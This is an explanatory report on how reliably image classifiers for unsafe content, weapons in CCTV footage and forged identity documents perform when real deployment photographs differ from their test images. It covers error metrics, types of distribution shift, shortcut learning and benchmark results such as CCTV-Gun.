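# How reliably image classifiers for prohibited imagery, weapons and forged documents work on real deployment photographs

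## What do these classifiers decide, and how do deployment photographs differ from test images?

A misuse classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an image for prohibited content, such as sexual or violent imagery, a weapon or a forged document. Web platforms, companies that run image generators, school districts and banks use these models because they have far more images than people could review.

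To build a classifier, developers collect images, have people label each one as prohibited or permitted, and adjust the model until its scores agree with the labels. They then measure the model on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. The test images often come from the same collection as the training images, and so from the same cameras, websites or staged scenes. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers traditionally deploy models on the assumption that the two sets of data closely match, and that this rarely holds in the real world. Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the population of images on which developers trained or tested a classifier and the population it is used on.

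### Three uses

Screening uploaded and generated pictures is probably the largest of the three by volume. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared eight classifiers that do this by labelling each image safe or unsafe. Web platforms use the classifiers alongside human moderators to find and remove unsafe images. Developers of text-to-image models place a classifier between the generator and the user, where a flag automatically blocks the image before the user sees it.

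Most of the older classifiers in that comparison combine a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, with a small component that uses those numbers to label the picture "safe" or "unsafe". The newer ones are vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text. An operator can write the content policy into the prompt and ask the model to judge the image. The answers can be wordy, so Qu and colleagues had to train a separate small language model to sort them into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

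Gun detection software takes a frame of security-camera video and draws boxes on it, each with a label and a score. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this task, requires boxes around handguns and people. In commercial systems, a person then checks what the software has flagged. In the usual sequence, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the software labels the objects in each frame and sends likely guns to a remote operations centre, and after validation an alert goes to the police, all reportedly in under five seconds. At VOLT AI, a security firm in Maryland, trained staff watch a few seconds of video on either side of the flagged moment (Igbonoba, *AI in School Security*, 2025). Customers of its competitor Omnilert may review alerts themselves, and Baltimore County's school district in Maryland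 does this for its more than 7,000 cameras. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff validate or cancel each alert and, under the protocol, notify the police only of validated ones. None of these systems can find a gun that is in a bag or outside the camera's view.

The third case is identity documents. A person opening a bank account remotely photographs a passport or identity card with a phone and uploads the picture. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the task of deciding whether the photographed document is genuine or is a print, a screen image or an altered card. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) lists the stages as capture, transmission and preprocessing, an automated decision, and human review where the rules require it. The organisation doing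 the identity check, which US guidance calls a credential service provider, acts on the flag. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), expects these providers to document, among other things, the technologies they use to validate evidence and the training of the staff who do the identity checks.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In all three uses the typical model produces a number, higher for images more likely to be prohibited, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags an image. Suppose a classifier has scored 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are truly prohibited, with these (invented) results:

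| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of prohibited images that the system misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted images that it wrongly flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Recall is the share of prohibited images that it flags, here 90%, which is one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged images that are prohibited, here 90 of 108, or 83%. Moderators and police dispatchers experience precision directly, because they see how often a flag turns out to be real.

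The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 0.87 for the table. The harmonic mean is close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

All these figures are measured at a single threshold. If the operator raises it, false positives fall and misses rise. Average precision (AP) instead averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold moves from strict to lax. It is the standard measure for object detectors, which also need a rule for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Yellapragada and colleagues report AP with this minimum set at 0.5. AP is useful for comparing detectors, but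 a school cannot use it to predict its daily number of false alarms, because that depends on the chosen threshold and on how much gun-free footage the cameras produce.

Document checking uses different terms for the same counts, which Das and colleagues trace to the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. "Prohibited" in the table corresponds to "attack document", and "flagged" to "rejected". The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attack documents that the system accepts as genuine, which is 10% in the example. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects as attacks, which is 2%. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. To reach it in the example, the operator would have to lower the threshold, which would reject more customers and accept fewer forgeries.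 The EER would lie between 2% and 10%.

An EER is not very useful to a bank that will accept only 1% of forgeries getting through. For that purpose, researchers fix APCER and report the resulting BPCER. BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100 are the rejection rates for genuine documents when APCER is 10%, 5% and 1%; the table corresponds to a BPCER10 of 2%. *FD-MAD* (2026), a paper on detecting morphed face photographs, recommends this form of reporting because it shows what share of genuine users are turned away at a given level of security. A series of competitions on identity-card PAD ranks entrants by a weighted sum, 0.2 × BPCER10 + 0.3 × BPCER20 + 0.5 × BPCER100, which gives the strictest setting half the weight.

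### Covariate, prevalence and policy shift

Here X is the image and Y is its correct label. A distribution shift is a change in how X and Y occur together, and it can happen in several ways. The names below follow a widely used taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, except that this report uses plainer terms for two of its entries. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates the taxonomy.

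Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the rule linking image to label, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. In document checking, the same kind of shift occurs between flatbed scans and phone photographs. A flatbed scanner works at 300 to 1,200 dots per inch under controlled light and preserves microprinting, whereas a phone adds perspective distortion, uneven light, motion blur and compression. A genuine card is still genuine in both images. The shift does no harm to an ideal classifier, but *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that any classifier short of the theoretical optimum can do worse, since it may have learned the rule badly for kinds of images that were rare in its training data.

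Prevalence shift (also called label shift or prior probability shift) is a change in the share of images that are truly prohibited. In its pure form, neither the prohibited nor the permitted images change in appearance. Gun detection is an extreme example. Yellapragada and colleagues took 1,616 frames from recordings of real robberies and shootings, and 1,597 of them contain a handgun, whereas a camera in a school corridor may run for years without recording one.

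If the 100 prohibited images in the running example were among 100,000 images instead of 1,000, the same classifier and threshold, with the same error rates of 10% and 2%, would still catch 90 of them, so recall would not change. But it would also flag 1,998 permitted images, which would reduce precision from 83% to about 4% and F1 from 0.87 to 0.08. An F1 score or a precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence at which it was measured. APCER and BPCER carry over between populations with different shares of fraud, provided the documents themselves look alike.

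Policy shift is a change in the rule for what counts as prohibited, so that the same image gets a different correct label. The technical literature treats it as a form of concept shift. It occurs most naturally in content screening, because companies write and revise the rules. *UnsafeBench* takes its eleven categories, which include hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. OpenAI updated that policy in January 2024 but kept the main categories, so the shift was probably mild. A platform that decided to stop allowing nudity in paintings would create a sharper shift overnight, even if the images it received stayed the same.

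People applying the same policy can label the same image differently. Three of the *UnsafeBench* researchers labelled the images using written definitions, and their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another team using the same definitions would have produced somewhat different labels to test classifiers against.

Real deployments usually involve more than one shift at once. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) treats the combination of covariate and prevalence shift as a separate case. A school that buys a gun detector should expect this combination, since its images will come from different cameras than the test images and almost none will show a gun.

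### Where the differences come from

In the gun literature, the main differences between test and deployment images are in camera and resolution. *CCTV-Gun* draws on three very different sources. The Monash set consists of acted scenes at 512 × 512 pixels, with 41 backgrounds and handguns averaging 25 pixels. The USRT set, from a mock attack, has 1920 × 1080 frames, many blurred by motion, with only three backgrounds and handguns averaging 47 pixels. The frames of real crimes are 320 × 240, with 76 backgrounds and handguns averaging 16 pixels. Older training images are even less like deployment footage. According to *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020), most public handgun datasets showed a weapon in profile filling the picture on a plain background.

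Objects look smaller at a distance and may be partly hidden. The holder's hand often covers most of a handgun, leaving only the barrel visible, a thin rectangle that is easily confused with background clutter or a mobile phone. Lighting varies by hour and season, which matters most outdoors. CBS News' *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns* describes a Colorado school district that runs its detector only on outdoor areas such as car parks and athletic fields, where summer sun, snow and winter coats all change the scene.

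Compression and resizing can damage the traces that give away a forged document. These traces are often very fine, such as the interference pattern of a photographed screen or the dot structure of a printer, and Das and colleagues warn that recompression in transit can alter them. Capture quality also seems to affect detection more generally. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (Grote, Tapia and Rathgeb, 2026) compared quality measures with the performance of three PAD algorithms on four sets of card images, and its results suggest that some of the measures can improve detection significantly.

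Countries differ in the layout, script and security features of their documents. Privacy law also keeps most real documents out of the test images for forgery detection. Of the nine public datasets or dataset families that Das and colleagues audited, only one contains material from real identity documents, in the form of small anonymised patches. The others use mock-ups, such as laminated paper and plastic cards, or wholly synthetic templates.

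Deployment photographs also contain new kinds of object. Igbonoba reports that a Texas district using VOLT's software received weapon alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard rifle. Generated images are a newer source of difference. Qu and colleagues found that they were noisier and more complex than photographs from the web, and often took forms that are rare in photographic training data, such as artistic renderings of violence or several pictures arranged in a grid.

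Some of the gap arises because people who assemble test sets tend to remove awkward images. *UnsafeBench* excluded 2,786 of its 12,932 collected images, more than a fifth, mainly because they were too blurred or otherwise unclear to label. *CCTV-Gun* discarded 650 USRT frames that contained neither a person nor a handgun. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but a platform still has to handle blurred uploads, and security cameras record empty corridors for much of the day.

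Most of these differences leave the correct label alone. A gun is a gun at any resolution, in any season and under any amount of compression, as long as enough of it remains visible for a person to tell. The exceptions depend on the use:

- A screenshot of a violent photograph is still violent, but a genuine identity card photographed off a screen counts as an attack, because the check asks whether the physical card was in front of the camera.
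- A change of country alters only the look of a passport. For sexual or hateful imagery it may alter the rule too, since ideas of what is unsafe vary with culture.
- With a prop rifle or a generated picture, the label depends on whether the policy covers replicas and drawings, and a policy written before they became common may leave the question open.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature, such as the background, and the label that holds in the training data but not in deployment. In one early firearm dataset, the gun pictures came from a database of films, television and video games, and the gun-free pictures were internet images of things such as flowers and animals. A classifier could therefore have scored well on it by recognizing film stills rather than guns.

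## Why can a high test score fail to carry over to deployment?

If a classifier earned its score on the firearm dataset just described by recognizing film stills, the score would be accurate for that dataset but would poorly predict performance in a school corridor. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Accuracy on the Line* that a low test error guarantees performance only on further samples from the same distribution.

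### Risk on the old and the new images

Let P be the population that supplied the training and test images, and Q the population in deployment. The loss ℓ(f(X), Y) is 1 when classifier f gets image X wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The risk of f is its average loss over a population, which here is simply its error rate:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The error on a held-out test set estimates R_P(f). Adding test images from P makes that estimate more precise but brings it no closer to R_Q(f).

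Under pure covariate shift there is a correction. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of image x in the two populations, then

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X) × ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Importance weighting estimates a classifier's error in deployment by reweighting the test images to match the mix of images there. Suppose 90% of a gun detector's test images were taken in daylight and 10% at night, and its error rate is 2% on the daylight images and 20% on the night images. Its overall test error is 3.8%. For a car park where half the footage is from the night, each daylight test image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 11%, which is correct for the car park as long as its night images resemble those in the test set.

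The correction fails where the test and deployment images do not overlap. If the car park uses infrared cameras and the test set has no infrared images, p(x) is zero, the weight is undefined, and there is no labelled image to apply it to, so the infrared error rate could be 1% or 60%. Very thin overlap is almost as bad. If only one of 1,000 test images was taken at night, it gets a weight of 500, and the estimated night error is either 0% or 100%. A new camera or a new country's identity card can easily produce images with no counterpart in the test set. Weighting does not help with policy shift either, because the old labels are then wrong.

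### What the Ben-David bound can and cannot tell a practitioner

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the deployment error that does not need the labelling rule to stay the same. For every classifier h in a family H:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The divergence d(P, Q), written d_HΔH in the paper, is based on how often two classifiers from the family disagree with each other. Each pair has a disagreement rate on P and another on Q, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs. Estimating it takes only unlabelled images. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of R_P and R_Q that any single classifier in the family can reach.

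To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on P by at most ½ d(P, Q), and their disagreement rate on P is at most the sum of their errors on P. Adding these inequalities gives the result.

A large λ means that no classifier in the family does well on both populations, so training on P alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for Q. Policy shift raises λ. If a platform reverses its rule for a tenth of its images and the images stay the same, λ is at least 0.1, because any classifier must misclassify each of those images under either the old rule or the new one.

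For a bank or a school, though, the bound is nearly useless for forecasting error. Calculating λ requires labelled deployment images, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. The divergence is also likely to be near its maximum of 2 for a large neural network, because such a flexible family probably contains two models that agree on the old images and disagree on the new ones. The bound is then above 100%. Estimating the divergence from m′ unlabelled images per population adds another term, 4√((2v log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′), where v is the VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With v and m′ both at one million, this term alone is about 21, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound also covers only total error, so a school could not use it to tell whether to expect missed guns or false alarms.

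Retraining a model to reduce the divergence is risky. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that train a model to represent the old and new images similarly. On three datasets with spurious correlations, most of these methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper promotes a rival method, but its explanation is plausible: matching the images overall can align backgrounds or colours instead of the objects.

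### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify by location. A rule based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would also have passed the first test, so that test could not show which of the three rules the network had learned.

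They also describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A document checker could go wrong in the same way if all the genuine cards in its training data came from one scanner and all the forgeries from another.

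Object detectors also learn shortcuts. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) varied how strongly an object's colour was linked to its category in the training images. Raising the strength of this link from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy on trucks by 4.2% in the biased setting but reduced average precision for trucks on unbiased images by 21%, a drop that testing only in the biased setting would have missed.

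Vision-language models also seem to learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them on growing shares of images with misleading cues. Their accuracy rose on images with unseen types of misleading cues but fell on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models may have learned new shortcuts.

### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes a shortcut improves the test score. Doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different failure. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores, and those models may behave differently on other images. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training,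 then determine which model the developer gets.

In one study, researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. All 50 models scored about 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which models would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. A larger model with far more pretraining scored much higher on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but its scores still varied about eight times as much on them as on ordinary images.

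In a second experiment, closer to deployment, the team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from training. The models' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Their calibration, which is the match between a model's scores and the true frequency of disease, could also differ. Two models had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new-camera set had only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a vendor that retrains a gun detector and gets the same test score can't be sure the update will behave like the old version on a customer's cameras.

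### The case for trusting the test score

Miller and colleagues found a much more regular relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones than this suggests. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line once the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy to a position on the normal curve. R², the share of the variation the line explains, was 0.996 for a re-collected ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras at new locations, probably the nearest analogue to a school's cameras, it was 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

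A straight line does not mean that accuracy carries over intact. In a simplified model with two equally common classes, Miller and colleagues show that

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

Here α is the factor by which the shift changes the distance between the classes, and γ is the factor by which it changes the spread within them. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that scores 95% on P gets about 87.5% on Q, and one that scores 99% on P gets about 94.8%, so their ranking stays the same.

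This is compatible with the results on random seeds, because the lines cover models from weak to strong, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same score. A buyer can reasonably prefer a detector scoring 95% to one scoring 80%, but has little basis for choosing between 95.0% and 95.2%.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Random pixel noise reduced R² to 0.44 on one dataset. Document checks may well resemble these cases more than they resemble the satellite images, since they too depend on fine texture.

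Later work suggests the finding is less general. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better test scores do worse after the shift. Noisy labels are a realistic worry in content screening, given the modest agreement among the *UnsafeBench* labellers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a spurious correlation turns the linear relationship into a moon-shaped curve.

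Two papers from 2025 question the benchmarks themselves. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are, and that models with higher accuracy on the original test set also do better on the shifted one because popular benchmarks leave out harmful shifts in spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which this trend reverses, and found coherent groups that sometimes made up more than half of the set. In its chest X-ray tests, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*. A method that searches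 for reversals can be expected to find some, so the size of the groups is more informative than their existence.

Good performance on one shifted test may not predict performance on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' scores on pairs of shifted test sets after removing the influence of their ordinary scores. The scores were positively correlated for some pairs and negatively correlated for others. That study used only text tasks. Miller and colleagues did not test gun detection, document checking or content screening, so anyone who relies on their line for a misuse classifier is assuming that it holds there.

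### Rare targets and false alarms

A classifier can also disappoint without getting any worse, as the earlier fall in precision from 83% to 4% showed. In general, the odds that a flagged image is truly prohibited are

(prohibited : permitted among flagged images) = (prohibited : permitted among all images) × recall / false positive rate

With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds by 90:

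| Share of images truly prohibited | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |

*Real-time Weapon Detection in Videos*, a 2022 conference paper by Nazeem, Bei and colleagues at Facebook, reports a much lower false positive rate of 0.07%, with a recall of 86%. They measured both on their own set of 33,000 images without weapons and 5,000 with weapons. With that mix of images, precision is 99.47%.

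A camera that submits one frame a second produces 86,400 frames a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.07% would mean about 60 false alarms a day. A district with 7,000 cameras, about as many as Baltimore County has, would get more than 420,000 false alarms a day. If one frame in a million showed a gun, precision would be about 0.12%.

These would be 60 separate alarms only if frames were independent, but consecutive frames from a fixed camera show nearly the same scene. A broom that looks like a rifle may trigger the detector for hours, while an empty corridor may never trigger it. The average would still be 60 flagged frames, but they would come in bursts, and software that merged each burst into one alert would send far fewer alerts.

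The 0.07% could also be too high or too low for a real site. About 85% of the gun-free images the team collected were deliberately difficult, with objects such as umbrellas, phones and brooms, so ordinary footage should be easier. But the images came from the team's own lab experiments, and a school's cameras and lighting would differ.

Prevalence shift changes only the first factor on the right of the odds formula, while covariate shift can change the second. If unfamiliar cameras raised the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.7%, the detector would flag about 600 gun-free frames a day instead of 60, no matter how rare guns were. So a school where nearly every alert is false cannot conclude from this alone that the detector performs worse on its cameras than in the lab. It would have to compare the false positive rates in the two settings.

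### A fixed threshold on new images

Operators usually choose a threshold on old data and then leave it in place, so even a small shift in scores can change the error rates. At a threshold of 0.6, Nazeem and colleagues' model has the false positive rate of 0.07% and recall of 86% quoted above, and at 0.5 it has 0.11% and 89%. If a new camera raised every score by 0.1, a threshold of 0.6 would act as 0.5 did before, and false flags would rise from 60 to 95 a day.

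A larger invented example separates two kinds of change. Suppose the scores of permitted images follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of prohibited images the same curve with mean 3.61. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. The operator keeps it while the scores move:

| Change on the new images | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
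| None | 1.0% | 90% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 96% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 78% |
| Permitted rise by 0.5, prohibited fall by 0.5 | 3.4% | 78% |

If every score shifts by 0.5, the classifier still separates images with guns from images without them as well as before, and shifting the threshold by the same amount restores the old error rates. If the scores of the two groups move closer together, no threshold can restore both error rates. A school could measure its new false positive rate on footage it knows contains no guns, but to measure recall it would need images of guns from its own cameras, which it is unlikely to have.

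Average precision and the equal error rate do not depend on the threshold the operator chose, so they cannot show that it is misplaced. Both would be the same in the first three rows of the table, although the operator in the third row misses more than twice as many prohibited images as the operator in the first.

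## How much accuracy do weapon detectors lose on cameras and scenes they were not trained on?

In 2023, Yellapragada and colleagues used their *CCTV-Gun* benchmark to compare five detectors on familiar and unfamiliar footage. The scenes in its Monash and USRT sets are acted, while its UCF set shows real crimes. For the within-set test, they trained each detector on part of one set and tested it on another part of it. For the cross-set test, they trained each detector on two sets and tested it on all of the third.

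All five detectors had already learned general object recognition from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, including people and knives but not guns. The table gives average precision (AP) for handguns on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | UCF, within | UCF, across | Monash, within | Monash, across | USRT, within | USRT, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
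| Faster R-CNN | 43.4 | 3.7 | 86.8 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 22.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 48.4 | 11.7 | 89.3 | 61.2 | 36.5 | 15.9 |
| DetectoRS | 54.5 | 10.3 | 87.4 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 25.7 |
| Swin-T | 57.4 | 6.8 | 91.7 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 26.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 56.7 | 7.7 | 88.2 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 27.3 |
| Average | 52.1 | 8.0 | 88.7 | 53.2 | 44.4 | 23.4 |

The loss is largest on UCF, the footage of real crimes, where the average AP falls from 52 to 8, or by about 85%. A detector would get an AP of 8 if it found a tenth of the guns at 80% precision and missed the rest. The detectors lose about 47% of their AP on USRT and about 40% on Monash.

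Detectors trained partly on real crimes did fairly well on the clear, staged images of the Monash set, but those trained only on staged scenes nearly failed on real crimes. Most developers probably train only on staged scenes, since they can hire actors but will find few recordings of shootings.

The within-set scores were also a poor guide to choosing a detector. Swin-T scored highest on UCF when trained on UCF, but fourth of five when trained on the staged sets. Deformable DETR rose from fourth to first. With only five detectors, these changes could be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume that the straight-line relationship reported by Miller and colleagues holds for guns.

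A school that relies on a published score may have footage that is harder than the test images and that the detector has not trained on. The averages in the table roughly separate these two effects. Among detectors trained on the same dataset they are tested on, AP is about 37 points lower on UCF than on Monash. It drops another 44 points on UCF when the training data includes no UCF images.

### Why the real footage was so hard

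The detectors also became much worse at finding people on UCF. AP for people was 86.5 to 89.5 when they were trained on UCF and 16.0 to 64.4 when they were trained on other data. On the Monash set, it fell by only 1 to 5 points.

People are much larger than handguns, and the detectors had learned to recognize them from COCO before they saw any security footage. So how robbers hold their guns can't fully explain the trouble on UCF. The images themselves probably matter more. Handguns take up about 5% of the frame's width in both the UCF and Monash sets. Detection software commonly enlarges frames to a standard size before analysing them. If it did so here, the UCF guns appeared at a familiar size but with much less detail.

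The researchers then trained the cross-set detectors further, or fine-tuned them, on images from the third set. On UCF, fine-tuning on 1,435 frames raised handgun AP from 3.7–11.7 to 32.2–56.7. Detectors trained on COCO and then directly on the same UCF frames, without any staged gun footage, scored 43.4–57.4. Four of the five did better this way, and the fifth did equally well. On Monash, earlier training on other gun footage helped four of the five detectors slightly. On USRT, it helped three by up to 3.4 points and hurt two by up to 3.8.

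Labelled footage from the same source restored accuracy on real crimes, but a school is unlikely to have any. It could stage scenes with a replica weapon on its own cameras, though Yellapragada and colleagues did not test whether that would be enough.

### How far to trust the comparison

The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table, because the within-set and cross-set scores come from different test images. On UCF, the within-set score uses 185 frames and the cross-set score uses all 1,616. This difference may have affected the USRT results for people, where all five detectors scored about 2 to 7 points higher across sets than within the set, although unfamiliar cameras should not make the task easier. Either the USRT test frames are harder than the rest of the set, or the detectors learned more about people from the other two sets than they could from USRT footage, which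 has only three backgrounds.

The within-set scores may also be too high. The researchers took two frames per second from 74 UCF videos, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If frames from one video ended up in both the training and test parts, a detector could score well by memorising the scene. Yellapragada and colleagues give the number of frames in each part, but neither version of their paper explains how they divided the frames. The USRT set has only three backgrounds, so its test frames almost certainly show places that also appear in the training frames.

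A stricter split would probably narrow the gap by lowering the within-set scores. Even if it cut the UCF average from 52 to a hypothetical 30, the drop to 8 would still be severe. The 8 would not change, because the cross-set detectors never trained on any UCF video. The cross-set score is also more relevant to how a detector will do on a new site's cameras.

Some of the low AP on USRT, both within and across sets, may come from the labelling rule. The researchers treated knives, shotguns and assault rifles in that set as background, so a detector loses points if it labels a shotgun as a handgun, even though a school would want that alarm.

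It is also hard to tell which difference between the sets lowers accuracy, because camera, resolution, lighting and behaviour all change together. The researchers did look at specific difficulties separately, by scoring detectors trained and tested on the same dataset on subsets of difficult test images. On 34 UCF frames with partly hidden handguns, AP ranged from 20.6 to 44.1, compared with 43.4 to 57.4 on the full test set. On the Monash set, average AP fell from 88.7 to about 77 on 17 blurred images, and to about 70 on 29 images containing similar objects such as mobile phones. These samples are small, but they suggest that hidden guns and lookalike objects reduce accuracy even on familiar cameras.

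### One distortion at a time

Changing the test images in only one respect separates the causes more cleanly. Corral-Sanz and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, using YOLOv5, a fast and widely used detector. They trained it on about 4,100 pictures of handguns and long guns, mostly of good quality, plus rotated and mirrored copies. They then tested it on 892 other pictures from the same sources, first unaltered and then with artificial distortions, so the only difference was in the input images (pure covariate shift).

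| Change to the test images | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Gaussian blur, strongest setting | 76.5% |
| Half the resolution, enlarged again with smoothing | 75.6% |
| One black patch over 30% of the picture | 71.9% |
| 1% of pixels turned black or white | 56.2% |
| Strong darkening | 55.5% |
| Half the resolution, enlarged again by copying pixels | 47.4% |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 15.1% |

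The pixel noise reduced recall more for handguns than for long guns. With 1% of pixels altered, recall fell from 74% to 41% for handguns and from 92% to 72% for long guns. With 5% altered, the detector found one handgun in twenty. Such noise is probably rare in modern digital cameras, whose low-light noise looks more like fine grain, so the last row is the least relevant to a school or a railway station. Darkness is a much more common problem, and in its strong form it made the detector miss a third of the guns it had been finding.

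In both resolution rows, the researchers discarded three quarters of the pixels and then enlarged the picture to its original size. The rows differ only in the method of enlargement, and recall was 28 percentage points higher with the smoother method, bilinear interpolation. Installers may therefore be able to avoid some of the loss on low-resolution cameras by changing a software setting.

None of the more realistic distortions reduced accuracy as much as moving from staged scenes to real crimes did in *CCTV-Gun*. The comparison is loose, because one study measured recall on clear pictures and the other measured AP on small guns in security footage. Halving the resolution of a clear picture also does less harm than halving that of a frame where the gun is 16 pixels long, because the clear picture starts with more detail. Real cameras combine these problems, and a dark, blurred, low-resolution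 frame could lower recall much more than any distortion in the table. Corral-Sanz and colleagues left combinations and motion blur for later work.

They ran one small test on outside images, using 100 pictures from a public collection of people carrying firearms. Recall for handguns hardly changed, at 76% compared with 74% on their own pictures. Recall for long guns fell from 92% to 38% (19 of 50). With so few long guns, the true figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, but even 52% is far below 92%.

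The researchers attribute the weaker results on this collection to its darker backgrounds, but that can't be the whole explanation if its handguns were as easy to find as before. Another possible cause is that the long guns in the training pictures came from image searches and stock-photo websites, which probably show a rifle clearly and in full, whereas people were carrying the long guns in the new pictures. The detector may also have labeled some of the missed long guns "handgun", which counts as an error in the test but would still raise an alarm.

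### False alarms in new scenes

Both studies mainly measure missed guns. Like the UCF set, the Monash set has almost no gun-free images (5 of 2,857), and every picture in the main test of Corral-Sanz and colleagues contains a firearm. These sets can't be used to measure how often a detector would raise an alarm in a corridor where nobody is armed, although AP does penalize a box drawn around a phone when a gun is in the same picture. The USRT set has about 2,180 frames that show a person but no handgun, though they come from only three cameras, and AP combines false alarms on those frames with missed guns in a single score.

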